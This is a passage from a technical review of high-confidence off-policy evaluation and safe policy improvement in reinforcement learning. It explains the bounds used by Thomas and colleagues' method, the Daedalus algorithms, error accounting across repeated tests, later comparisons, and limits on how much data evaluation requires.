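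These four numbers come from a single log, but later tests gave much the same ranking. In the dissertation, Thomas compared the inequalities over 100 repetitions on a gridworld, another version of mountain car and an advertising simulator. Theorem 1 gave the tightest exact bound in almost every case. Anderson's was sometimes tighter when there were few trajectories, but both bounds were then too loose to be very useful.

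### The advertising test

Thomas and colleagues then used their advertising simulator to compare the inequalities. In the simulator, the baseline gets about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the candidate gets about 0.086. They used the candidate's figure only to check the bounds.

With two million baseline trajectories, Theorem 1 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 clicks per visitor, just above the baseline's 0.0765. The older inequalities gave much lower bounds, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound never rose above −22. Two million trajectories is a lot of data, but the company's website gets that many visitors within a few weeks.

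A bound of 0.077 guarantees an improvement of less than 1%, although the true improvement is about 12%. Thomas and colleagues thought so small a guarantee might not justify the cost of switching, so they collected another three million trajectories from the baseline. This raised the bound to 0.0803, which guarantees an improvement of 5%. They then deployed the candidate for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all six million. The paper prints the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081.

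This sequence has a statistical problem. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who computes an interval, finds it inconclusive and collects more data. The final sample size then depends on the earlier results, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a size fixed in advance. If a company really did proceed this way, it couldn't treat the last of the three bounds as a strict 95% bound. The chance that any of the three is too high is still at most 15%, and a company that plans to compute three bounds can keep the overall confidence at 95% by using δ/3 for each. None of the three bounds here was too high, since the true value was 0.086.

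Thomas and colleagues also plotted their confidence that the new policy would perform above each possible floor, to show a company the risk of a loss as well as the chance of a gain. Thomas later pointed out that the confidence levels in such a plot don't apply to all the floors at once. A company should therefore choose its floor before looking at the plot.

The dissertation repeats the exercise for a different company, in the Fortune 20, with a horizon of ten and the shifted per-decision estimator. This time, 100,000 trajectories were enough to put the 95% lower bound on the candidate's click rate, 0.447%, above the baseline's click rate of 0.432%. The candidate's click rate was 0.496%. A tenth of the log came from a policy that chose between the two classes of advertisement at random. This result is more encouraging than the first because it needed only a twentieth of the data, but the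 shorter horizon probably explains much of the difference.

### Two approximate alternatives

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of non-negative values, which makes it very conservative for most of them. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore offers two alternatives that need less data but rely on assumptions that are usually false. A learning algorithm that uses either of them is semi-safe instead of safe.

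Student's t-test gives the bound

μ ≥ mean(X) − t × s/√n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. It assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve, which becomes approximately true as n grows. With a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, the t-test clears a floor of 0.55 with about 1,100 trajectories instead of 5,900.

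How large n has to be depends on the distribution. A common rule of thumb is that n should be more than 30, but Phan and colleagues show that when values come from a skewed log-normal distribution, the distribution of their averages is still visibly lopsided at n = 80.

The other alternative is a version of the bootstrap called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"). The computer draws n values at random from the log, with replacement, and records their mean. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes roughly the fifth percentile of the means, adjusted for bias and skew, as the 95% lower bound. This method assumes that the values in the log represent the true distribution well, but a trajectory missing from the log is also missing from every resample.

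Thomas and colleagues measured how often each method fails by drawing samples from a right-skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 100. They ran 100,000 trials, with between 20 and 2,000 values per sample. A 95% bound is allowed to exceed the true mean in up to 5% of trials. The bound from Theorem 1 never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while BCa's stayed around 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the test for the dissertation with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was somewhat above 5%.

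This gamma distribution is a fairly easy test. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest value in the mountain-car log was more than 1,600 times the mean. We therefore can't infer much about the most extreme cases from the measured error rates.

In those cases, the t-test's errors mostly happen to fall on the safe side. If one enormous value accounts for nearly all of a sample's mean, the standard error s/√n is about as large as the mean. Subtracting 1.65 standard errors then leaves a negative bound, so a single lucky trajectory can't get a candidate through the test.

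Rare disasters are more dangerous because the skew is then in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital scores survival as 1 and death as 0, the candidate treats patients exactly as the baseline does, and 95% of them survive. In a log of 20 patients, the chance that nobody dies is 36%. The sample variance is then zero, and the t-test gives a lower bound of 1, which is above the true value of 0.95. Every bootstrap resample also has a mean of 1. With the threshold at 1, Theorem 1 would give about 0.55. Larger logs have the same problem if the bad outcome is proportionately rarer, and a false guarantee matters most in applications like this.

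The bootstrap has another weakness when combined with weighted importance sampling, as Thomas recommends for approximate bounds. When the log is small, that estimator stays close to the baseline's expected return, so if the candidate is worse than the baseline, the bound is too high much more than 5% of the time. Thomas considers this tolerable because the result is still a reasonable lower bound on the baseline's return, so it won't make a worse policy look like an improvement. This reasoning holds if the floor is the baseline's expected return. If a user accepts a small loss and sets the floor lower, the method could easily pass a policy whose expected return is below it.

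Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate methods by pointing out that medical researchers routinely use BCa, and by arguing that with many trajectories the bell-curve assumption may be a smaller error than the assumption that the world stays the same. The second argument is reasonable for a website whose visitors change from week to week. The first is weaker, because in an ordinary medical study no patient counts a thousand times as much as another. For advertising, needing less data probably justifies an error rate of about 5% instead of at most 5%, but that is much harder to justify for drug dosing.

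### Tighter exact bounds since 2015

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which resamples from a fitted model of the environment, still describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped". But there has been progress on the inequalities themselves.

Phan and colleagues found the first bound proven never to be looser than Anderson's, and they name safe reinforcement learning as one of its uses. Their bound can be substantially tighter for small samples of ordinary bounded values. However, it becomes identical to Anderson's when the far end of the possible range is too distant, as it usually is for importance-weighted returns, so it seems unlikely to help much with long trajectories.

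For problems with a single decision, Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive exact bounds that don't require knowing the largest possible weight. In their example trial, most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1000. Most of the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest is 1,000, and a margin based on the largest would be far too wide. Their margin depends on the observed variance instead. The bounds also hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a company can keep collecting data and switch policies as soon as the bound rises above the floor.

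*A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) gives a lower bound that is also valid at every sample size. It requires only that the values can't be negative and that their true mean is at most 1. Theorem 1 cuts large values at a threshold, but Mineiro's formula passes them through a logarithm, so no data has to be set aside to choose a threshold. Mineiro proves that the process behind this bound is at least as powerful as the one behind a widely used relative of Maurer and Pontil's bound.

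In one of Mineiro's simulations, a program chooses among 20 actions and explores a tenth of the time. The largest weight appears after about 100 decisions and visibly lowers the older bound but does not affect the new one. Computing the new bound for a million decisions took about 20 milliseconds on a laptop. The simulations cover only single decisions, but the importance-weighted returns of whole trajectories satisfy both of his conditions, so the bound applies to them too.

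## How does a learner use the guarantee to choose its next policy?

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues split the baseline policy's data into two parts. The learner searches one part for a promising candidate policy, then uses the other part once, to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the performance floor, the learner returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

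### Why one log can't both suggest a policy and test it

A simpler learner would use the whole log to compute a bound for every policy, then return the policy with the highest bound. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments, and the error rates were much too high. He compares it to a scientist forming a hypothesis from some data and then testing it on the same data.

Testing more policies can raise the chance that the learner returns a bad one. Suppose two policies are both below the floor and δ is 0.05. For each policy, up to 5% of the logs that the baseline might have produced would put its bound above the floor. If these are different logs for each policy, the learner returns a bad policy up to 10% of the time, which is 2δ. If the two policies are so similar that the same logs mislead the learner about both, the figure stays at 5%. With 20 bad policies and different misleading logs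 for each, the limit reaches 100%, and a learner searching through policies with adjustable settings tries far more than 20.

Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing only one policy:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set, and return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor.

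The guarantee doesn't depend on how step 2 works. The learner chooses its candidate before it uses the test set, so a candidate below the floor passes with probability at most δ. A badly programmed search wouldn't make the learner unsafe, only useless, because hardly any candidate would pass.

The test set can be used only once. If the candidate fails and the analyst tests the runner-up on the same trajectories, the error rate can reach 2δ, as in the two-policy case. Changing the search settings and rerunning the procedure until a policy passes also raises the possible error rate.

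Someone who wants to test several candidates can pay for it in advance. *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, allows each of K candidates an error probability of δ/K, so that the total stays at δ. It requires the user to fix the candidates, the scoring rules, the thresholds and all preprocessing before looking at the test data. (Its bound concerns a low quantile of the results instead of their average, but the accounting is the same.)

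Dividing δ among several candidates lowers the 2015 bound only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the earlier example with a threshold of 10, a mean of 0.60 and 10,000 trajectories, the lower bound was 0.564. Testing ten candidates at δ = 0.005 each would reduce it to 0.551, which is still above the required 0.55. Thomas listed testing several candidates as future work, along with finding a better way to divide the data, since he had chosen the one-fifth share by rule of thumb.

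### Predicting which candidates will pass

Any algorithm that learns from logs could propose the candidate, but most look for the highest expected return and may find a policy that has no chance of passing the test. In the earlier 20-step example, the expected return is 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for the cautious candidate and 0.9 for the bold candidate. With 4,000 test trajectories, the lower bound would be about 0.54 for the cautious candidate and about 0.03 for the bold one. Only the cautious candidate's bound is above the baseline's expected return, so a learner would get a modest improvement by proposing it and none by proposing the bold candidate.

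So the learner has to use the search set to predict the bound that the test set will give. It does this the same way it chooses the threshold c, by putting the search set's figures into the formula with the size of the test set as n. (For the bootstrap, it draws resamples as large as the test set.) Suppose a log of 10,000 trajectories is split into 2,000 for the search and 8,000 for the test, with the same threshold, mean and variance as before. The 2,000 trajectories alone would give a bound of 0.50, but the predicted bound for the test is 0.56. If the floor is 0.55, the learner can expect this candidate to pass, even though the search set alone couldn't show that it is good enough.

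Each policy then gets a score:

- its estimated expected return, if its predicted bound reaches the floor;
- its predicted bound, if not.

Among the policies the learner expects to pass the test, this rule picks the one with the highest estimated return. If the learner expects none to pass, the rule picks the one it predicts will come closest. The rule estimates expected return with weighted importance sampling. This estimator is biased, but the bias doesn't weaken the safety guarantee because it affects only which candidate is tested.

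Thomas and colleagues use CMA-ES to find the policy with the highest score. This general-purpose optimiser tries a batch of settings and centres the next batch on the better ones. The learner has to recompute the predicted bound for every setting it tries, and Thomas and colleagues name the computing time as one of the method's two main drawbacks. The other is that the method tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

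### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, choosing a policy that looks very good on the search set but then fails the safety test. This happens because the best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 100 equally good policies each had an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.25 above the true value. The safety test protects the user from such mistakes, but each one wastes a chance to improve the policy. Thomas reports signs that candidates often look safe in the search and then fail the test.

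His remedy is to keep the candidate close to the baseline. The learner considers only policies of the form

μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π_b(a|s),

where π can be any policy and α, between 0 and 1, is its share of the mixture. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

Mixing also limits the importance weights. In the 20-step example, the cautious and bold candidates both mix the baseline with a policy that always picks B. The cautious one has α = 0.2 and a largest weight of 38, and the bold one has α = 0.8 and a largest weight of about 127,000. A small α makes a policy easy to evaluate but limits how much it can improve on the baseline.

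The learner chooses α by cross-validation on the search set, without using the test set. It divides the search set into up to 20 groups. For each value of α, it searches for the best mixed policy using all the groups but one, scores that policy on the group it left out, and repeats this until it has left out each group once. It then takes the α with the highest average score and runs the search once more on the whole search set. If the log has 50 trajectories, the search set has ten, which make five groups of two. This is very little data, but cross-validation still helped in the experiments.

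The mixture uses the same α in every state, so it limits the candidate's influence even where the log has plenty of data. SPIBB, a later method, follows the baseline only for state-action pairs that are rare in the log (*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) addresses the same trade-off with real logs from two banks' websites. The larger log covered 12 offers and four million visits, and a random policy had chosen the offers for 250,000 of those visits. The researchers divided these 250,000 visits into a validation set, which they used repeatedly to pick the best policy, and a test set for the final bound. They trained their policies on the rest of the log. Each new policy showed a random offer a tenth of the time. A larger random share made a policy easier to evaluate but made it perform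 worse. The paper therefore advises comparing the bounds of two policies only when both use the same share.

### Daedalus: deploy, gather data, repeat

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also describes a method for improving a policy many times. Thomas and colleagues named it Daedalus, after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be cautious. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the baseline. Each round has four steps:

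1. Run the approved policy with the highest estimated return for a set number of trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search for a candidate and test it.
4. If the candidate passes, and its estimated return is higher than that of every approved policy, add it to the list and discard the test set.

If a candidate policy fails the test, the learner keeps the test set and adds to it, so the next candidate is tested on more data. If the candidate passes, the learner starts collecting data with the new policy. These trajectories are usually more informative than the original baseline's about policies that are better still.

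Thomas and colleagues kept the floor at the original baseline's estimated performance, so the guarantee protects only against falling below the original baseline. A new policy could still be worse than the one it replaces, because the learner ranks the approved policies by estimates that have no guarantee. The user can guard against this by raising the floor after each success, but fewer candidates would pass.

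Other researchers have adapted the scheme. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes "Daedalus-style solutions" for tasks with a set of formally specified requirements. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) criticizes the 2015 method for not exploring actively and instead uses a varied set of safe policies to gather data.

### How errors add up over many rounds

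In any one round, Daedalus approves a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Over k rounds, the probability of at least one such error is at most min(1, kδ). The original paper mistakenly gave this limit as 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* and credited Dohyun P. Kim with pointing out the mistake. The dissertation already had the right formula.

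With δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the chance of at least one error is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after 20. If the rounds were independent, the formula 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ for k rounds would give 40% and 64%. But the rounds share search data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figures still hold.

In the dissertation's advertising experiments, one round uses 25,000 trajectories, which Thomas equates with a week of data from a small company. A company that ran a round every week at δ = 0.05 would have no guarantee over the whole period after 20 weeks, although each test's error rate would still be at most 5%. It could instead divide the 5% among a year's 52 tests, allowing each about 0.1%. For a given threshold, this roughly doubles the range term in the bound and increases the variance term by 44%. A busy website could probably collect enough data to offset these increases, but they would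 be a serious problem for a hospital with few patients.

### Daedalus2 and the reused test data

Daedalus throws away four fifths of its data every time it succeeds. Daedalus2 works the same way but keeps the test set, so its test data grows with every round. It also uses the test data when estimating which approved policy to run.

Reusing test trajectories for later candidates breaks the separation between search and test. If the first candidate passes, the learner runs it, and the new trajectories influence the choice of the second candidate. The learner then tests the second candidate partly on the same trajectories it used to test the first. Those trajectories have therefore influenced which policy is now being tested, and their importance-weighted returns may no longer be unbiased estimates of that policy's expected return.

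Thomas and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because the old test data influence the search only through the decision about which policy to run next. The two-policy argument supports this for the second round. Depending on its result, the first test leads the learner to one of two second candidates. The test of each candidate has an error probability of at most δ, so the second test's error rate is at most 2δ. This worst-case limit grows with each further round because there are more possible sequences of results.

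With the bound from Theorem 1, Daedalus2 is still strictly safe until the first change of policy, because the baseline has gathered all the data up to that point. The argument for using it after that is practical. Thomas and colleagues think the bound is so conservative that its excess caution far outweighs the bias, which is plausible but unproven. They recommend Daedalus2 and used it for all their experiments with repeated improvement, so the published results don't show how fast the strictly safe version learns.

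### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a four-by-four gridworld, the mountain-car problem and an advertising simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data. They set δ to 0.05 and the floor to the baseline's estimated performance.

The first mountain car experiment measured how much data a single improvement takes, over 100 repetitions. With 50 trajectories, the strict bound from Theorem 1 never led to a change of policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, and cross-validation reduced this to 400. The t-test needed less data than the strict bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods found an optimal policy. Across the experiments, the bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, but only 40 of those were in the test set, which is very few for an approximate method.

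Improving the policy repeatedly gave higher returns from the same amount of data. With 200 mountain-car trajectories, the single-step method with either approximate bound reached an expected return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Cross-validation helped most at the start, so Daedalus2 used it only until the first success.

The observed error rates were far below the permitted 5%. The learner never approved a policy below the floor in the gridworld or the advertising simulator, and it did so in less than 0.6% of cases in mountain car. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The advertising results come from only ten repetitions, and ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% per run. The baselines also left a lot of room for improvement, so a search would seldom propose a worse policy. A near-optimal baseline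 would be a much harder test of the guarantee, because most changes to it would make it worse.

Thomas found only one earlier family of methods with a comparable guarantee, conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002. In the gridworld, it needed more trajectories to change the policy once than his methods needed to reach a near-optimal policy. He calls the comparison unfair, because Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to show how data requirements grow with the size of a problem. Their method also has the advantage of guaranteeing an improvement with high probability when the current policy is far enough from optimal, whereas a safe learner in the 2015 sense may return "No Solution Found" forever.

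### Why hundreds of trajectories were enough

The earlier advertising test needed two million trajectories to show that a candidate was better than the baseline. It needed more than mountain car mainly because the improvement was smaller relative to the range of possible returns. On the rescaled range, the candidate's expected return was only about 0.0005 above the baseline's. In mountain car, the baseline's expected return was about 0.2, and the learner found policies that reached 0.86.

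Even with a threshold of 1, the lowest that the procedure allows, the range term in the bound is about 8.6/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Getting this term below 0.6 takes 15 trajectories, while getting it below 0.0005 takes more than 17,000, before allowing for variance or larger weights.

The task was also easier because the learner could choose any policy, so it looked for one that the available data could support. The earlier test had to evaluate a single candidate from an ordinary learning algorithm that ignored the bound.

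The dissertation's reruns fit this explanation. In the gridworld, 50 trajectories were enough only for the bootstrap with cross-validation, while 700 were enough for every version. In mountain car, the strict version again needed hundreds. For advertising, however, Thomas used logs of 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories, while the original paper's graph stops at 3,000. Expected returns range from 0.06 to 0.2 in the original graph and from 0.0027 to 0.0046 in the dissertation's. The dissertation's range matches the click rates of real advertisements, so tens of thousands of visitors is the better estimate of what an advertiser would need.

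Even that figure is probably optimistic. The horizon was ten decisions instead of the 20 in the earlier test, and the learner seems to have started from a click rate of about 0.27%, the rate Thomas reports for choosing between the two classes of advertisement at random. A random policy is much easier to improve on than one a company has already tuned. Thomas says that many problems remain out of reach, particularly those with long trajectories or with a candidate very different from the baseline.

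### A comparison on simulated buses

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared Daedalus with four newer methods on a simulated bus service. The buses follow a fixed route but can leave it to pick up passengers who have requested a ride, and the policy decides when they should. Three of the newer methods (implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and TD3 with behaviour cloning) learn a policy from a log but don't test it against a floor. The fourth, Hi-CoLA itself, tries to maximise the 2015 lower bound directly.

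The table shows passengers served per hour, averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes. In the first column of results, the learner starts from a simple rule for leaving the route, and in the second, it starts from a policy that decides at random.

| Method | Rule-based baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.07 | 53.56 |
| Daedalus | 57.51 | 56.29 |
| TD3 with behaviour cloning | 59.97 | 53.78 |
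| Implicit Q-learning | 61.39 | 61.13 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61.95 | 55.72 |
| Hi-CoLA | 63.52 | 63.41 |

Daedalus improved the figure by 0.77% and Hi-CoLA improved it by 11.30% when they started from the rule-based baseline. Both gains were larger from the random baseline, at about 5% for Daedalus and about 18% for Hi-CoLA.

Hi-CoLA searches for a policy much more quickly by using a neural network to predict each policy's bound instead of recomputing it. It first makes many slightly altered copies of the baseline, discards any that behave too differently from it, and computes a 90% lower bound for each of the others from a single log. It then trains the network to predict the bound from a policy's settings. It adjusts the settings step by step to raise the predicted bound, and stops when the policy has moved too far from the baseline.

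The 2015 guarantee doesn't carry over to the final policy, because Kang and colleagues describe no fresh safety test of it. Each bound used to train the network holds with 90% confidence on its own, but the bounds all come from the same log, and that confidence doesn't apply to them jointly. The final policy is usually not one of the policies with a computed bound, so its bound is only the network's prediction. A procedure that searches for the highest prediction will favour policies for which the prediction is too high. Kang and colleagues say that their method gives a "deploy-or-not certificate", but the method as described doesn't provide one. The simulations show that the policies improved, which is empirical evidence rather than a guarantee.

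The learner could easily close the gap by running Hi-CoLA on part of the log and using the rest to compute the 2015 bound once, for the final policy. Hi-CoLA would then be a faster way to do the search step. Even with that test, the guarantee would cover the average number of passengers, not the worst 5% of outcomes in the table.

### A test of both variants on single decisions

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep a separate test set in *Policy Learning with Abstention*. They study single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and compare their method with two variants of the 2015 method. One variant uses the strict bound with cut values, and the other uses the t-test.

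Their learner first finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal. When these policies disagree about a patient, it can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline policy. The new policy therefore departs from the baseline only where the evidence is fairly clear, instead of moving the same distance from it everywhere. A bonus for abstaining controls how often the learner abstains. Five bonus sizes give up to five candidate policies. The learner tests them in turn on the held-out data, starting with the smallest bonus, and returns the first one that passes. Each test has an error probability of δ/5.

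They used artificial data with between 200 and 5,000 patients, and varied both the noise and the gap between the baseline and the best possible policy. Over more than 2,000 repetitions with δ = 0.05, their method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 patients or more, it found an improvement more often than either variant of the 2015 method and had the largest average gain. (The paper shows the improvement rates and the 2015 variants' error rates only in graphs.) With 500 patients or fewer, a simpler method did best, which runs a single test on the policy with the highest estimated value.

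The form of the test probably explains part of the advantage. Sawarni and colleagues compute a bound on the difference between the candidate and the baseline, using the same patients for both, instead of comparing the candidate's bound with a fixed floor. Wherever the two policies make the same choice, the difference is zero and adds no noise. A candidate that changes the treatment of only a few patients is therefore much easier to approve.

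Their bound assumes a bell curve, however, so the method is semi-safe in the 2015 terminology, and the t-test variant is the fairer comparison. The assumption is reasonable in their experiments because each patient received each treatment with a probability of at least 0.1, so no importance weight could exceed 10. Over 20 decisions with the same probabilities, a weight could reach 10²⁰, and the bell curve would be a poor approximation.

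## How much baseline data is needed at the least?

The minimum amount of baseline data depends on whether the goal is to evaluate one candidate policy or to find a near-optimal one. For evaluation, a better estimator might need fewer trajectories than importance sampling, though the problem itself limits how well any estimator can do. Finding a near-optimal policy takes more data, and in the worst case the amount grows exponentially with the horizon.

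### How the noise grows with the horizon

The noise in importance sampling depends mainly on the average squared weight. In the 20-step example, where the baseline picks A and B equally often, each choice multiplies the cautious candidate's weight by either 1.2 or 0.8. Their squares, 1.44 and 0.64, average 1.04. The baseline makes its choices independently, so the averages multiply, and after 20 steps the average squared weight is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. For the bold candidate, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, and their squares average 1.64, so the average squared weight after 20 steps is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

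Dividing the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight gives roughly the *effective sample size*, the number of trajectories from the candidate policy that would be equally informative. Suppose chance gives every trajectory's return the same variance, σ². The average return over n runs of the candidate would then have variance σ²/n. Importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight, which multiplies this variance by the mean squared weight.

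| Horizon | Mean squared weight, cautious | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories | Mean squared weight, bold | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 676 | 141 | 7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 456 | 19,800 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 141 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | almost 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 3 × 10²¹ | almost 0 |

Even the cautious candidate becomes hard to evaluate at 100 steps. The mean weight at each step is 1, so the mean squared weight is above 1 whenever the two policies differ, and multiplying the weights across steps makes it grow exponentially with the horizon. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. A candidate could pick B with probability 0.6 over 20 steps and have a mean squared weight of 2.2, but to stay at 2.2 it could pick B with probability only 0.544 over 100 steps and 0.51 over 2,000. The largest shift from the baseline that can be evaluated with a fixed amount of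 data therefore shrinks with the square root of the horizon.

Per-decision weighting helps by multiplying early rewards by fewer ratios, but it still multiplies the last reward by the full product. Liu and colleagues derive conditions under which the variance of per-decision weighting grows only polynomially with the horizon, while that of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide. For the cautious candidate, 1,000 baseline trajectories have an effective sample size of 456, so they should be as informative as 456 trajectories from the candidate itself. Ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate only as accurate as 17 such trajectories would, because the weights multiply the typical level of the return as well as its random variation. Weighted importance sampling largely avoids this problem and matches the accuracy of about 290.

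Estimating the mean squared weight from the log itself is also risky. For the bold candidate, most of the 19,800 comes from trajectories with 19 or 20 Bs, which the baseline produces about once in 50,000 trajectories. In a log of 1,000 trajectories, the average squared weight is usually below 100. The estimate is therefore far too low in the cases where the most data is needed.

### How well any estimator could do on a single decision

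Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, worked out how much of this noise is avoidable when there is only one decision. For an action with importance weight w, average reward r and reward variance σ², the mean squared error of importance sampling is

[mean of w²σ² + variance of wr] / n.

The first term comes from randomness in the rewards. The second comes from luck in which actions the baseline happened to take.

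They then proved a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator. The bound is at least a quarter of the first term divided by n, and it approaches the full first term divided by n as n grows. It doesn't include the second term, so a better estimator can avoid that part of the error. In the 20-step example, the actions completely determine the return, so all the noise comes from the second term. Anyone who noticed that each B earns a twentieth of a point could calculate both candidates' expected returns without any weighting.

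The limit also depends on actions missing from the log. If the baseline takes some action 1% of the time and the candidate always takes it, a log of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of never including that action. Such a log is equally likely whether the action's reward is always 0 or always 1, so any estimate from it is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. This alone makes the worst-case root-mean-square error at least 0.3.

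A simple alternative to importance sampling is to average the rewards for each action, then weight these averages by the candidate's action probabilities. Li, Munos and Szepesvári point out that this is the same as importance sampling with the baseline's observed frequencies in place of its true probabilities. If the baseline was expected to take an action 100 times but took it 130 times, using the observed frequency corrects for the extra 30. As the log grows, this estimator's error approaches the best possible. But with little data and many actions, it can do much worse than importance sampling because it has no average for actions missing from the log.

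Ma, Zhu and Jiao (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that knowing the baseline's true probabilities can help, which Li, Munos and Szepesvári had thought unlikely because observed frequencies worked so well. When the probabilities are known, an estimator that switches between the two methods has an error within a constant factor of the best possible at every sample size. When they are unknown, any estimator's squared error can be larger by a factor proportional to the number of actions the candidate uses. A website that records its program's probabilities therefore has an advantage over a hospital that has to estimate its doctors' probabilities.

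### Jiang and Li's limit for sequences

For sequences of decisions, Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. They used the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result about how precise an unbiased estimate can be. For a single trajectory,

variance ≥ mean(v₁) + mean(w₁²v₂) + … + mean(w_T²v_{T+1}),

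where w_t is again the product of the first t ratios. Each v_t measures how much the environment's response at that point changes the return that the candidate can expect. The last one, v_{T+1}, covers randomness in the final reward. With n trajectories, the limit is this sum divided by n.

The theorem applies when observations and actions come from finite sets, there is no discounting, and the only reward arrives at the end. The estimator also cannot assume anything about which parts of the past matter, so every different history counts as a different state. Jiang and Li chose this last condition because each extra assumption makes an evaluation's result less credible.

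The 20-step example meets these conditions with a small change. Suppose that the return is a single reward at the end, either 1 or 0, and that the chance of a 1 equals the share of Bs. The expected returns are still 0.6 and 0.9. Only the final reward is random apart from the choices themselves, so only the last term of the sum remains. For 1,000 trajectories, the limits are:

| Candidate | Standard error of importance sampling | Lowest standard error of any unbiased estimator |
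|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Bold | 4.4 | 0.48 |

A better estimator would help a great deal with the bold candidate but would still be useless at this sample size. Reducing its standard error to 0.05 would require about 91,000 trajectories for the bold candidate and fewer than 200 for the cautious one.

The theorem's limit applies only to unbiased estimators. A biased estimator that ignored the log and always returned 0.5 would be off by only 0.4 for the bold candidate, which is less than the standard error of 0.48. That estimate would be worthless as evidence, but a sensible biased estimator could also have an error below the limit.

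An estimator can also be more accurate if the analyst can assume that different histories lead to the same state. For that case, Jiang and Li proved a second limit, which replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio. This ratio is how often the candidate reaches a given state and takes a given action there, divided by how often the baseline does. If the state in the bold candidate's problem reflected only the latest choice, the mean square of this ratio would be at most about 2.7 at every step, however long the trajectory. The exponential growth therefore arises when early actions have long-lasting effects, or when the analyst is unwilling to assume that those effects fade.

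### When evaluation needs exponential data

Li, Munos and Szepesvári remarked at the end of their paper, without a formal proof, that the data needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, whichever estimator is used. Their example is a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves forward, the other goes back to the start, and only the last state can give a reward. A baseline that regularly goes back almost never reaches the last state, so its log contains almost no evidence about how much reward a new policy that always moves forward would earn.

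*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* gives a proof for a case that looks much easier, and its author verified the main results in the proof checker Lean. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or the lower corridor. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. The candidate policy always continues, so its expected return depends entirely on which corridor the first "continue" leads to, which is the only unknown in the problem.

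The baseline takes every action with a probability of at least 1/6 and spends at least a third of its time in each corridor after the first step. But once it passes through a gate, its corridor depends only on the last gate it passed, and the trajectory carries no information about the first step. With 24 steps, only about one trajectory in 22,000 avoids every gate. Estimating the candidate's expected return to within 1/8 with 90% probability takes 43 baseline trajectories of four steps, or 143,982 of 24 steps. Seven trajectories from the candidate itself would be enough at either length.

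These figures are for the best possible estimator, which also has a full description of the two possible environments. Even this estimator discards every trajectory that passes through a gate. Importance sampling gives those trajectories a weight of zero, which seems wasteful but is unavoidable in this problem.

The result depends on two features: the agent can't see which corridor it is in, and the baseline's behaviour depends on its own earlier actions. If the log showed the corridor right after the first step, four trajectories would be enough. Medical records plausibly have both features, since a doctor can't observe everything about a patient and chooses a treatment partly based on earlier ones. But the example is a worst case, and real records may be far more informative.

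### Finding a near-best policy

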